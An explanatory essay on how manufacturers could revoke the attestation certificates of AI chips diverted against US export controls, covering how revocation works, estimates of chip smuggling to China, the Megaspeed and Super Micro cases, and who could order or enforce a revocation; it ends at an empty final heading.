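# Revoking the identities of diverted AI chips, and who must enforce it

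## What a chip identity is and what revoking it changes

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA sells to data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Diversion means moving a chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorization does not allow. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, from an interview with a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it can be diverted at each sale.

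Advanced chips can carry a secret key and a certificate from the manufacturer, which together can be used to prove the chip's identity. If the manufacturer learned that a chip had been diverted, it could revoke the certificate as a sanction, and anyone who then checked the chip's identity would find that the certificate had been revoked. No public record shows a manufacturer doing this to an AI chip, and whether it would achieve anything depends on who checks chips' identities.

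### How many chips are at stake

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so the only figures are estimates from models. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives the most detailed public estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. In physical chips, the median is about 466,000. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries, which US rules generally permit.

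Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), discounted them for false or inflated claims, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each one moves in a year, then allowed for chips that never pass through a broker. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, though both estimates rest on guesses. The biggest guess is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and an interval of 10 to 80 (a footnote gives 10 to 60), drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

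The known cases are uncertain as well. About two fifths of the alleged total are chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, NVIDIA said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI's model does allow for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

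The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) modelled smuggling in 2024 alone and estimated a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares customs records from the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. This comparison does not rely on indictments, but it covers only one route and gives a dollar value, not a number of chips.

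The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which in late 2026 put the restricted NVIDIA hardware in China above 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* estimated the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power rating of a single processor, which gives 1.5 million if all are B200s and about 2.1 million if all are H200s. The top of Epoch AI's range, about 1.1 million chips, would draw only 1.1 gigawatts at a kilowatt each. Shipments in 2026 may explain part of the gap, and if SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole servers, its figure represents fewer chips. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count that would resolve the difference.

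None of these totals could serve as a revocation list, because to revoke a certificate, a manufacturer must know which individual chip was diverted. Most diverted chips have probably gone undetected, so nobody can identify them.

### From a key in the chip to a decision about it

A chip's identity is a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with the private key, which must stay secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary used below. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols.

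A factory can generate a chip's private key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, but it then has to keep the key secret along the whole path. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself, so the secret never leaves it. This makes the factory's job easier, but the factory still has to make sure that the public key it records came from that chip. Otherwise an attacker could get their own key certified as genuine.

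The manufacturer then signs a device certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to a given genuine chip. It normally uses its most valuable key, the root key, to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys, and uses those keys to sign the device certificates. A checker who holds only the root's public key can follow the signatures from any chip's certificate back to the root.

A documented example is the BlueField-3, a network processor, not a GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes its six levels of certificates. The top three ship in the device's software image. NVIDIA adds the fourth during production and keeps it in write-protected memory. The device generates the fifth and sixth at every boot, and they contain hashes (short fingerprints) of its hardware configuration and firmware. It signs its reports with the sixth certificate's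 private key.

The certificate to revoke is the fourth, assuming that NVIDIA gives each device its own, as the timing suggests. Revoking one of the top three would presumably invalidate the identity of every device beneath it, and revoking a boot-time certificate would achieve little because the device generates those itself.

Attestation is a chip's signed proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs. Birkholz and colleagues assign the work to roles. The chip is the attester. The manufacturer is the endorser, who vouches for the chip's key. The verifier is the service or program that checks the proof, and the relying party is whoever decides, on the verifier's result, whether to trust or serve the chip. With a verifier that checks for revocation, a run goes like this:

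1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number.
2. The chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signed package is the evidence.
3. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a replayed recording. It follows the certificates up to a root it already trusts, looks up whether the issuer has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with known-good values.
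4. The verifier signs an attestation result.
5. The relying party applies its own policy to that result, and serves the chip or refuses it.

Revocation comes in at step 3 and refusal happens at step 5, and different organisations may control the two steps. Neither step is automatic. Birkholz and colleagues say that how a verifier validates signatures is critical to security, but their architecture does not standardise it, so whoever configures the verifier decides whether it checks revocation data at all. A relying party can also receive a bad result and carry on. From here on, "enforcement point" means a place where a failed check leads to a refusal that the chip's operator cannot simply ignore.

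How soon a revocation takes effect can also depend on how the result reaches the relying party. In RFC 9334's background-check model, the relying party forwards the chip's evidence to the verifier, which returns the result. In the passport model, the chip's side obtains the result and presents it to relying parties, possibly several times. If the manufacturer revokes the certificate on Tuesday, a relying party can still accept a result from Monday until it exceeds that party's age limit.

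### How an issuer publishes a revocation

Certificates usually have an expiry date. An issuer can revoke a certificate before that date by publishing its withdrawal, and there are two standard ways to publish a withdrawal.

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a file that the issuer signs and reissues at intervals. It contains the serial numbers of the revoked certificates, the date of issue and normally the date by which the next list will appear. The checker downloads the whole list and searches it. Anyone can carry a copy into an isolated data center and use it there, though it goes out of date. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the checker instead sends the identifier of one certificate to a server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This answer can be more current than a list, but the checker needs a connection, and the request shows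 the server's operator which certificate is being checked and from what network address. With either method, a checker that cannot get the information must either accept the certificate (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail).

In both cases the issuer does no more than make a statement available. It sends nothing to the chip.

### A leaked key and a diverted chip

The standard reason to revoke a certificate is that someone has obtained the private key. Anyone with a copy of the key can pose as the chip from any computer, so a signature no longer proves that the chip made it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example relevant to export controls, in which a chip signs reports of its own location and an attacker who extracts the key can fake them. Relying parties have their own reason to want to know about a leaked key, since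 they are the ones it could be used to deceive.

A diverted chip's key is still secret, its firmware may be exactly what the manufacturer shipped, and every signature it makes is genuine. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A leaked key destroys a chip's trustworthiness but diversion does not, so revoking a diverted chip's identity amounts to asking other people to stop trusting it.

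Engineers built revocation for leaked keys, and it suits diversion less well. A smuggled GPU is still a real GPU, and as far as attestation can show, a customer's data is as safe on it as on a lawful one. The customer's reason to refuse it therefore has to come from law, contract or conscience rather than security. Revoking for diversion also makes the meaning of "revoked" less clear to people who check for security. A CRL entry can carry a reason code, and the standard codes include one for a compromised key, but the closest one for diversion is "privilege withdrawn", which has nothing to do with where goods are. A leaked key also stays leaked, whereas a chip revoked for diversion may be returned or turn out never to have left. For such cases, the standard does provide a certificate hold, a suspension that the issuer can lift.

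RFC 9334 suggests another way to handle a device that is genuine but unwelcome. Its example is a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The company relies on the manufacturer's endorsement to establish that a laptop is genuine, then checks its own list of keys to decide whether the laptop may connect. Similarly, a relying party that admits only chips whose keys it has enrolled would turn away an unfamiliar diverted chip without any revocation. With a revocation list, by contrast, a chip is admitted unless somebody has reported it. Enrollment requires each relying party to know its chips in advance, so it suits a company with its own fleet much better than an open marketplace.

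### What revocation is not

People easily confuse revocation with four other measures, each of which a government or manufacturer could use with or without it.

A serial-number blocklist identifies hardware by the number on its label or in its records, while the serial numbers in a certificate revocation list (CRL) belong to certificates. Labels can be removed, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes a US prosecution in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from the equipment. A check that makes the chip sign something is much harder to cheat than a check that reads a sticker, because the chip's private key can't be removed like a label. But investigators who seize an invoice will probably find the sticker numbers on it, so the manufacturer needs production records that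 link each number to a certificate.

Trade blacklists target companies. When BIS adds a firm to its Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019, the restrictions apply to anyone who would export to that firm. Chips the firm already has keep their certificates and attest as before. A manufacturer can revoke a chip's identity even if the chip's holder is unknown or not on any list.

A revoked GPU still computes as fast as before, whereas a remote shutdown would stop it from computing. The hardware for remote shutdown barely exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a licence and disables essential circuits without one. Ansari says this family of mechanisms still needs research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of work by leading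 chip firms, plus four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chips that have already been smuggled would not have the blocks.

When a manufacturer withdraws vendor support, it stops supplying repairs, updates, spare parts or advice. This is a dispute between seller and customer that third parties get no signal of, so a marketplace that checks the chip's certificate would still see a valid one. Losing support may still hurt the holder more than revocation if they depend on the manufacturer and not on anyone who checks certificates.

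### An example with 1,600 chips

In a hypothetical case, an operator lawfully buys 1,600 chips, and somebody diverts 400 of them. Of those, 300 go to a closed private cluster, which its holder runs for its own use with no outside party checking the chips. The other 100 end up for rent on an online marketplace. The manufacturer investigates and revokes 420 certificates, covering all 400 diverted chips and, by mistake, 20 that never left the operator's data center.

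| Chips | Where they are | Certificate | Who might check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | Closed private cluster | Revoked | Nobody, by default |
| 100 | Rented out through a marketplace | Revoked | The marketplace or its customers |
| 20 | With the operator, lawfully | Revoked by mistake | The operator's customers and service providers |
| 1,180 | With the operator, lawfully | Valid | The same |

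The manufacturer has found every diverted chip, and fewer than one in twenty of its revocations is wrong, but revoking the chips has a much more limited effect. It loses 100 diverted chips their customers, a quarter of the total, if the marketplace checks certificates and refuses revoked chips, and has no effect on their customers otherwise. The 20 honest chips revoked by mistake may well fare worst, because their operator deals openly with customers and suppliers, who are the people most likely to run a check.

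The reasoning behind the example can be set out in steps:

1. Revoking a certificate publishes a fact about a chip and changes nothing inside it.
2. A published fact binds only those who look it up and act on it.
3. Those who hold diverted chips have no reason to look it up.
4. Therefore revocation affects them only through other people who do look, and from whom they need something.

A manufacturer might write firmware or drivers that fetch the revocation list and refuse to run a revoked chip. The refusal would then come from that software, not from the revocation itself, and it would work only if the holder could not remove or replace the software.

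Holders of diverted chips generally have no reason to check revocation status unless they mean to rent out or resell the chips, in which case their customers might care. A gray-market buyer may want to test whether a chip is genuine before paying for it, but can do that by following the signatures to the manufacturer's root and skipping the revocation check. If the manufacturer revokes only for diversion, a revoked chip is still genuine. An OCSP query would also reveal to the manufacturer that the chip is in use, and from what address, which gives the buyer a reason not to send one.

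Revocation could reduce smuggling even before anyone refuses a chip. If buyers expect revoked chips to be harder to rent, resell or maintain, they will pay less for smuggled ones, and some smuggling will no longer be worth the risk. That seems right, and the effect could matter more than the refusals themselves. But the size of the discount depends on how much refusal buyers expect from the same outsiders. A buyer who plans to run 300 chips in a closed cluster until they wear out would ask for hardly any discount, unless the cluster needs something from outside, such as a driver update or a software licence, that a supplier will give only to a chip with a valid certificate.

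## Who may order a revocation, and on what evidence

Only the holder of an issuing key, or a party it has authorised, can sign a revocation that a checker will accept. For NVIDIA's chips, that means NVIDIA. Anyone else who wants a certificate revoked must persuade or compel the company, and should be able to show that a particular chip went somewhere it was not allowed to go. BIS has no order designed for this purpose, and how far its existing orders would apply can only be inferred.

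### The manufacturer

GZERO Media reports that NVIDIA already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines, and to take part in in-person inspections. A right to revoke could be added to these contract terms, so that a buyer agrees in advance that its chips may lose their certificates if it makes a false statement or blocks an inspection.

Such a clause would bind only the buyer who signs it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a sales network in which some customers buy from NVIDIA, some from server builders, and some through a few large distributors and many small resellers. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came "from our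 customers' customers' customer". NVIDIA's clause would bind that last customer only if every seller in between had passed it on.

NVIDIA might answer that it needs no contract to revoke a certificate, because the certificate is NVIDIA's own statement, which it can withdraw at any time. But a lawful holder paid for a chip with a working identity, and one that lost cloud customers after a revocation could claim that NVIDIA had failed to meet its obligations under the sale. Neither argument has been tested.

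The argument for letting the manufacturer decide is mostly speed. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and BIS did not restrict the company until November 2026. But outsiders cannot see how NVIDIA decides. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without any Federal Register notice, and that the US government's account gives no reason for NVIDIA's step. NVIDIA could also profit from revoking too rarely or too often. GZERO Media reports that inspections often fall to local salespeople at NVIDIA and at Super Micro, a server maker, who have an incentive to sell. A manufacturer could also use revocation to punish lawful resale that undercuts its new chips.

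The law gives NVIDIA a further reason to hesitate. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert it. BIS guidance says that warning signs create a duty to inquire, and that exporters may not "self-blind". Revoking a certificate for diversion would create a dated record that NVIDIA believed a specific chip had been diverted. The EAR forbid anyone to service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, so NVIDIA could hardly keep supporting the chip after that date. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to delay revocation or avoid it altogether.

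### BIS and its four kinds of order

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, or send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. It can also issue a denial order, which cuts a named party off from US exports, or add a company to the Entity List. None of these measures specifically addresses certificates, so the last column below is an inference from what each one does.

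| Order | What it does now | Could it reach a chip's certificate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence condition | Binds the company that receives the licence, for the exports it covers | Probably, for future sales, if BIS wrote in a duty to revoke and the licensee was the manufacturer or could bind it |
| "Is informed" letter | Requires a licence for transactions that BIS specifies | Not directly, since it governs shipments and not chips already delivered |
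| Denial order | Bars a party from US exports, and bars others from servicing exported items it holds | In part: it might stop the manufacturer from supporting the chips, but imposes no duty to publish a revocation |
| Entity List entry | Requires a licence for exports to the listed party | No |

The licence condition is the most promising of these, because BIS can write it before the chips leave and the exporter accepts it along with the licence. It would not cover chips that left without a licence or under an older one. The exporter may also be a server builder with no control over NVIDIA's issuing key, in which case BIS would need a matching promise from NVIDIA.

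For chips already abroad, a denial order comes closest to an order to revoke. Its standard wording defines the servicing it prohibits as installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. A manufacturer's online service arguably tests a chip when it checks the chip's attestation, so the manufacturer would have to refuse the denied party's chips. That reading is speculative, and even if it were correct, the manufacturer would only be refusing to run a check. A verifier run by somebody else would still find a valid certificate. Denial orders can still harm a company without affecting its chips' identities. When BIS activated one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks because it could no longer buy US parts and software.

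The Entity List's extra licence requirements apply when a listed entity "is a party to the transaction", according to the Federal Register notice of the Megaspeed listing. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides which entities to list. It adds an entry by majority vote but removes or changes one only by unanimous vote, according to an earlier notice (Federal Register, 2025). To add a company, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, from specific and articulable facts, that the company is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This test judges a company's likely conduct, not where a particular chip went, which is the question in a revocation for diversion.

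Congress could give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power to order revocations, and bills such as the Chip Security Act would add other controls on chip exports. The newest regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not establish that power. Its consequences for foreign persons who help evade the rule are Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions.

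Unlike NVIDIA, BIS can demand records from suppliers, send agents abroad and work with prosecutors. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it could use these powers on many chips. They say its budget is small and its technology outdated, and they do not expect even the $450 million that the administration has requested for fiscal 2027 to make up the shortfall. BIS also answers to an administration that trades export controls against other aims, which matters more to foreign buyers than the agency's budget does.

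### Courts, other governments and an international body

US courts can order the forfeiture of illegally exported goods. Once a court has given the government title to a batch of smuggled chips, the government, as their owner, could ask NVIDIA to revoke their identities. If NVIDIA refused, prosecutors might turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts order third parties to help carry out their decisions. This is inference, and the nearest precedent is unsettled. In 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the Act to order Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI open a locked iPhone. A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request, and the government dropped the California case before a higher court could rule.

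The best argument for making revocation depend on a court is that a court would hear evidence. But a criminal case is about what the defendants did, so a jury can convict someone of conspiring to export servers without deciding which processors were inside them. The case may also take years, during which the chips keep running.

Other governments have legal authority over chips and companies in their territory, but not over NVIDIA's issuing key, unless they can put pressure on a local subsidiary. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, in The Korea Times, quotes Singapore's prime minister as saying "We do not enforce America's export controls". His government is investigating Megaspeed for alleged false declarations about server purchases, an offence under Singapore law. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports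 that after the November listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data center operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysian customs officers are also checking whether anyone re-exported chips imported for or through Speedmatrix, one of the listed firms.

Malaysia's advice could do more than a revocation, since a data center that follows it denies the company electricity and space. Local officials can also inspect a warehouse without a foreign government's permission. But if they had a say over certificates, it would be hard to refuse other governments the same right. If NVIDIA revoked certificates at Malaysia's request, China could ask it to revoke those of chips belonging to a company that Beijing had sanctioned.

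No international body has the power to order a revocation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regime that could halt dangerous training runs, with a global registry of chips and chain-of-custody tracking, and cites the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models. Such a registry would supply much of the evidence that revocation needs, but the paper does not assume that the political will exists. Diversion also breaches one country's export rules, so an international body would first need a rule that its members shared. The body could more easily report what its inspectors found and leave each country or manufacturer to act on it, much as nuclear inspectors report to governments.

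### An owner who reports a theft

A chip's owner has the simplest claim to a revocation, because the chip is its own property. Industry rules for web certificates offer a model. They require an authority to revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours of a written request from the customer who holds it. The model doesn't fit chips neatly, because the manufacturer usually issues the certificate before it knows the buyer, and may never learn who owns the chip after two or three resales.

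Someone who reports a theft may also be lying. A seller could report chips stolen after selling them, to extort the buyer. A lender and a borrower could both claim the same servers. An operator that had sold its chips to a smuggler might report a burglary to explain an empty rack, although the revocation would then at least apply to chips that had been diverted. A manufacturer could reasonably ask for proof of purchase and a police report, and place the certificate on hold until it had checked them.

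### From a box to a certificate

Whoever gives the order, it has to name certificates, while investigators mostly find evidence about boxes, invoices and companies. No manufacturer has published a procedure for getting from one to the other. Judging by how companies build servers, it would go roughly like this:

1. An investigator obtains a server's serial number from an invoice, a shipping record or the machine itself.
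2. The server builder looks up which processor boards it installed under that number. A typical NVIDIA server holds eight GPUs.
3. NVIDIA looks up which chips it mounted on those boards, and which certificate it issued to each chip.
4. NVIDIA adds the certificates' serial numbers to its revocation list, with a date and a reason code.

The second step fails if a repair swaps a board and nobody updates the record. The first step is the weakest because it starts from paperwork or a label.

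Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness, since people can forge documents and hide buyers behind layers of companies. BIS has the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings, but these records cover past shipments and do not show which chips are in a given data center today. Its general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only operators with Data Center Validated End User status, a standing authorisation to receive chips, must keep them and report twice a year.

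On-site inspections get a high rating, but the Super Micro case shows how they can fail. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker, as the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that a Southeast Asian firm, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants sent large numbers on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent. Super Micro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant.

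Prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of non-working dummy servers for the manufacturer's auditors and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and affix labels and serial number stickers on the boxes and dummies. Some press accounts report that the stickers came off the real machines, but the Department of Justice does not say so. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds the indictment's allegations that the group arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases to suggest that Company-1 had room for all the servers it was buying.

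If that is right, an inspector who copied down serial numbers would have recorded chips as being in a Southeast Asian warehouse while they were running in China, and a manufacturer relying on the inspector would not have revoked the chips' certificates. Conversely, if someone put a sticker with a lawful server's serial number on a smuggled server and police seized the smuggled one, the manufacturer might revoke the lawful owner's chips.

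Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work, look for tampered labels and check the identity of the people showing them round. They note that one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors could also make each chip sign a nonce, which a dummy cannot do and which would identify the chip's certificate. An operator might pass the challenge over the internet to the real chip in another country, so the inspector would also need to time the answer.

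Delay-based location checks use trusted servers at known places to measure how long a chip takes to respond. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose response takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response may result from distance or a congested network, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A failed check is therefore weak evidence for revoking a chip's identity, though it is a good reason to send an inspector.

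It also works only on chips that someone has switched on. Avellar and Grunewald say it offers little visibility during shipping and storage. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Senate testimony that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, which leaves a smuggler plenty of time.

NVIDIA's own tool for this is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as optional software for customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some overseas specialist AI cloud providers to use the tool, so that Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips they have and where. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is fewer than the 136,000 or more that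 Megaspeed alone bought. The tool would help with revocation mainly by keeping a record tied to each chip from the day it starts work. But when a chip stops reporting, it may have failed, or its operator may have switched it off, sold it or smuggled it, and NVIDIA would have to find out which.

### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed has raised much suspicion but has not produced a public list of diverted chips. The Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. As Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* recounts it, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales, and carried out a check at Megaspeed with Singaporean officers the next month. The Justice Department then took the lead. The two departments promised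 to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against the company.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Licence applications will face a presumption of denial, though goods already in transit could be delivered under the old terms if the transaction finished within 30 days. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post on the rule, points out that BIS neither claims to have proved a diversion nor identifies any chips that reached unauthorised users.

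The companies dispute the suspicion. Megaspeed said a week before the listing that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has hired a US law firm to review its GPU inventory. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary Apex, one of the seven, "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as collateral. MSFusion, another listed firm, denies any ownership link to Megaspeed.

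Huang testified that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. He said the decision not to sell to Megaspeed was made because Megaspeed refused to let NVIDIA look at all the boxes. GZERO Media links the decision to the Commerce Department's questions, and both may have played a part.

Outside experts disagree even about how much the listing restricts future purchases. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to NVIDIA processors. His reasons are that most of these chips are made in Taiwan and that BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an entry to more foreign-made goods. According to the article, however, a separate rule already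 covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the presumption of denial does restrict Megaspeed's purchases of them.

A chip belongs on a revocation list if it has been found in China, but not merely because nobody has located it. NVIDIA's audit in late 2025 left some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for. If NVIDIA had revoked them, it would have had to reinstate most of them after its later visits. If it had treated Megaspeed's Entity List entry as grounds to revoke every chip the company had bought, it would have marked them all as diverted on a finding of risk, including many that its own staff had seen in place.

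### One chip, a batch or an intermediate certificate

When investigators know that chips have gone missing but not which ones, a manufacturer may be tempted to revoke more broadly. The hypothetical operator had 1,600 chips, 400 of them diverted. If the manufacturer knows only that the 400 came from that order, it could revoke all 1,600 certificates, 1,200 of them wrongly.

Another option is to revoke the intermediate certificate that signed the chips' own certificates, which removes the need to match serial numbers. If that intermediate signed for 100,000 chips and 400 were diverted, the 99,600 lawful chips would also fail the check. A stolen intermediate key would justify revoking them all, but diverting chips does not expose that key.

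A manufacturer could limit the damage by using a separate intermediate certificate for each customer or country. It would have to know the buyer when it certified the chip, though, and resale would make the grouping less accurate. Foreign buyers would also have good reason to dislike an arrangement that let someone revoke a whole country's chips with one entry. If investigators can identify only the batch, a certificate hold on it does less harm than a permanent revocation, but it still warns the operator's customers during the investigation.

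### Russian websites and internet addresses

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western certificate authorities revoked or declined to renew website certificates held by sanctioned Russian bodies, including banks. They did not need an order naming each certificate, because US and European sanctions forbid companies to deal with listed parties, and a certificate authority provides its customers with a continuing service. The Entity List contains no such general ban. This suggests that Treasury sanctions on a chip's holder would put more pressure on a manufacturer to stop vouching for the chip than anything BIS now issues.

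Russia's digital ministry responded in March 2022 by opening its own certificate authority and telling citizens to use browsers that accept it, such as Yandex's. Russian banks could still serve customers at home, but people using browsers that did not accept the new authority, including Chrome, Firefox and Safari, saw a warning. Chip holders could work around a revocation with less effort. A Chinese marketplace would not need a new authority, because it could keep trusting NVIDIA's root key and ignore NVIDIA's revocation list.

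Internet addresses are a closer parallel, since a handful of registries keep the records for everybody. In November 2011 Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, to lock the registration of four blocks of addresses linked to a criminal network. RIPE NCC complied at first. In January 2012 it lifted the lock because it had concluded that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and it went to court for clarity. Later, when the Dutch government told it that addresses count as economic resources under European Union sanctions, it froze sanctioned members' registrations. Those members could not transfer their addresses but kept them. A chip manufacturer could copy this freeze by refusing to update a suspect chip's records while leaving its certificate valid.

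The registries also issue certificates that state who holds which addresses, and network operators use these to reject false routes. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) showed that an authority in this system, or a government that compelled one, could invalidate a single holder's records with little damage to its neighbours. A 2014 follow-up, *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman and colleagues), proposed that a revocation should carry the affected holder's signed consent, and that checkers should raise an alarm when that consent is missing. Requiring consent can't work for diverted chips, because a smuggler would never give it. The alarm could still help, since lawful owners would learn at once if their chips were revoked.

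### One government's power over other countries' chips

NVIDIA and AMD are American companies. If verifiers around the world rejected revoked chips, the United States could drive away a foreign cloud company's customers by directing one chipmaker to publish a list of revoked chips. Foreign governments already worry about American control of hardware they have paid for. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, a model designed for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any remote shutdown mechanism. A power to revoke would give such governments stronger grounds for that worry and a reason to buy from someone else.

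Publishing the grounds for each revocation would help somewhat. Besides the standard reason code, a manufacturer could state what kind of evidence it relied on and who requested the revocation. Such statements may still omit important details. BIS publishes a general ground for each addition to the Entity List, but the Megaspeed rule does not specify the products involved or their intended recipients. Investigators will resist disclosing more while a criminal case is open, because details may warn the smugglers.

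A public log would make secret revocations harder. Web certificates already go into append-only logs that anyone can search, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that are missing from them. If verifiers accepted a revocation only once it appeared in such a log, a foreign operator could see it immediately and compare it with other revocations. The log would not prevent abuse, though, and the operator's customers may have left by the time anyone objects.

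Joint signatures go further by preventing any single party from revoking alone. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and a revocation needs *k* of them to sign. Any *k* parties can then force a revocation, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. With five parties and a threshold of three, any three can do either. Raising the threshold to four makes a revocation harder to force but lets any two parties block it. If the five were the manufacturer and four governments, two governments friendly to a smuggler's customers could, at that threshold, keep a diverted chip's certificate valid indefinitely. An independent auditor or a cloud industry group might be a safer signer, though a company in that role still has to obey the courts where it operates.

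Joint signatures also protect only parties whose verifiers require them. A standard revocation list carries a single signature, so a verifier that nobody has reconfigured would accept a list that NVIDIA had signed alone under a US order.

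## Soft-fail checks and stale lists in the web's certificate system

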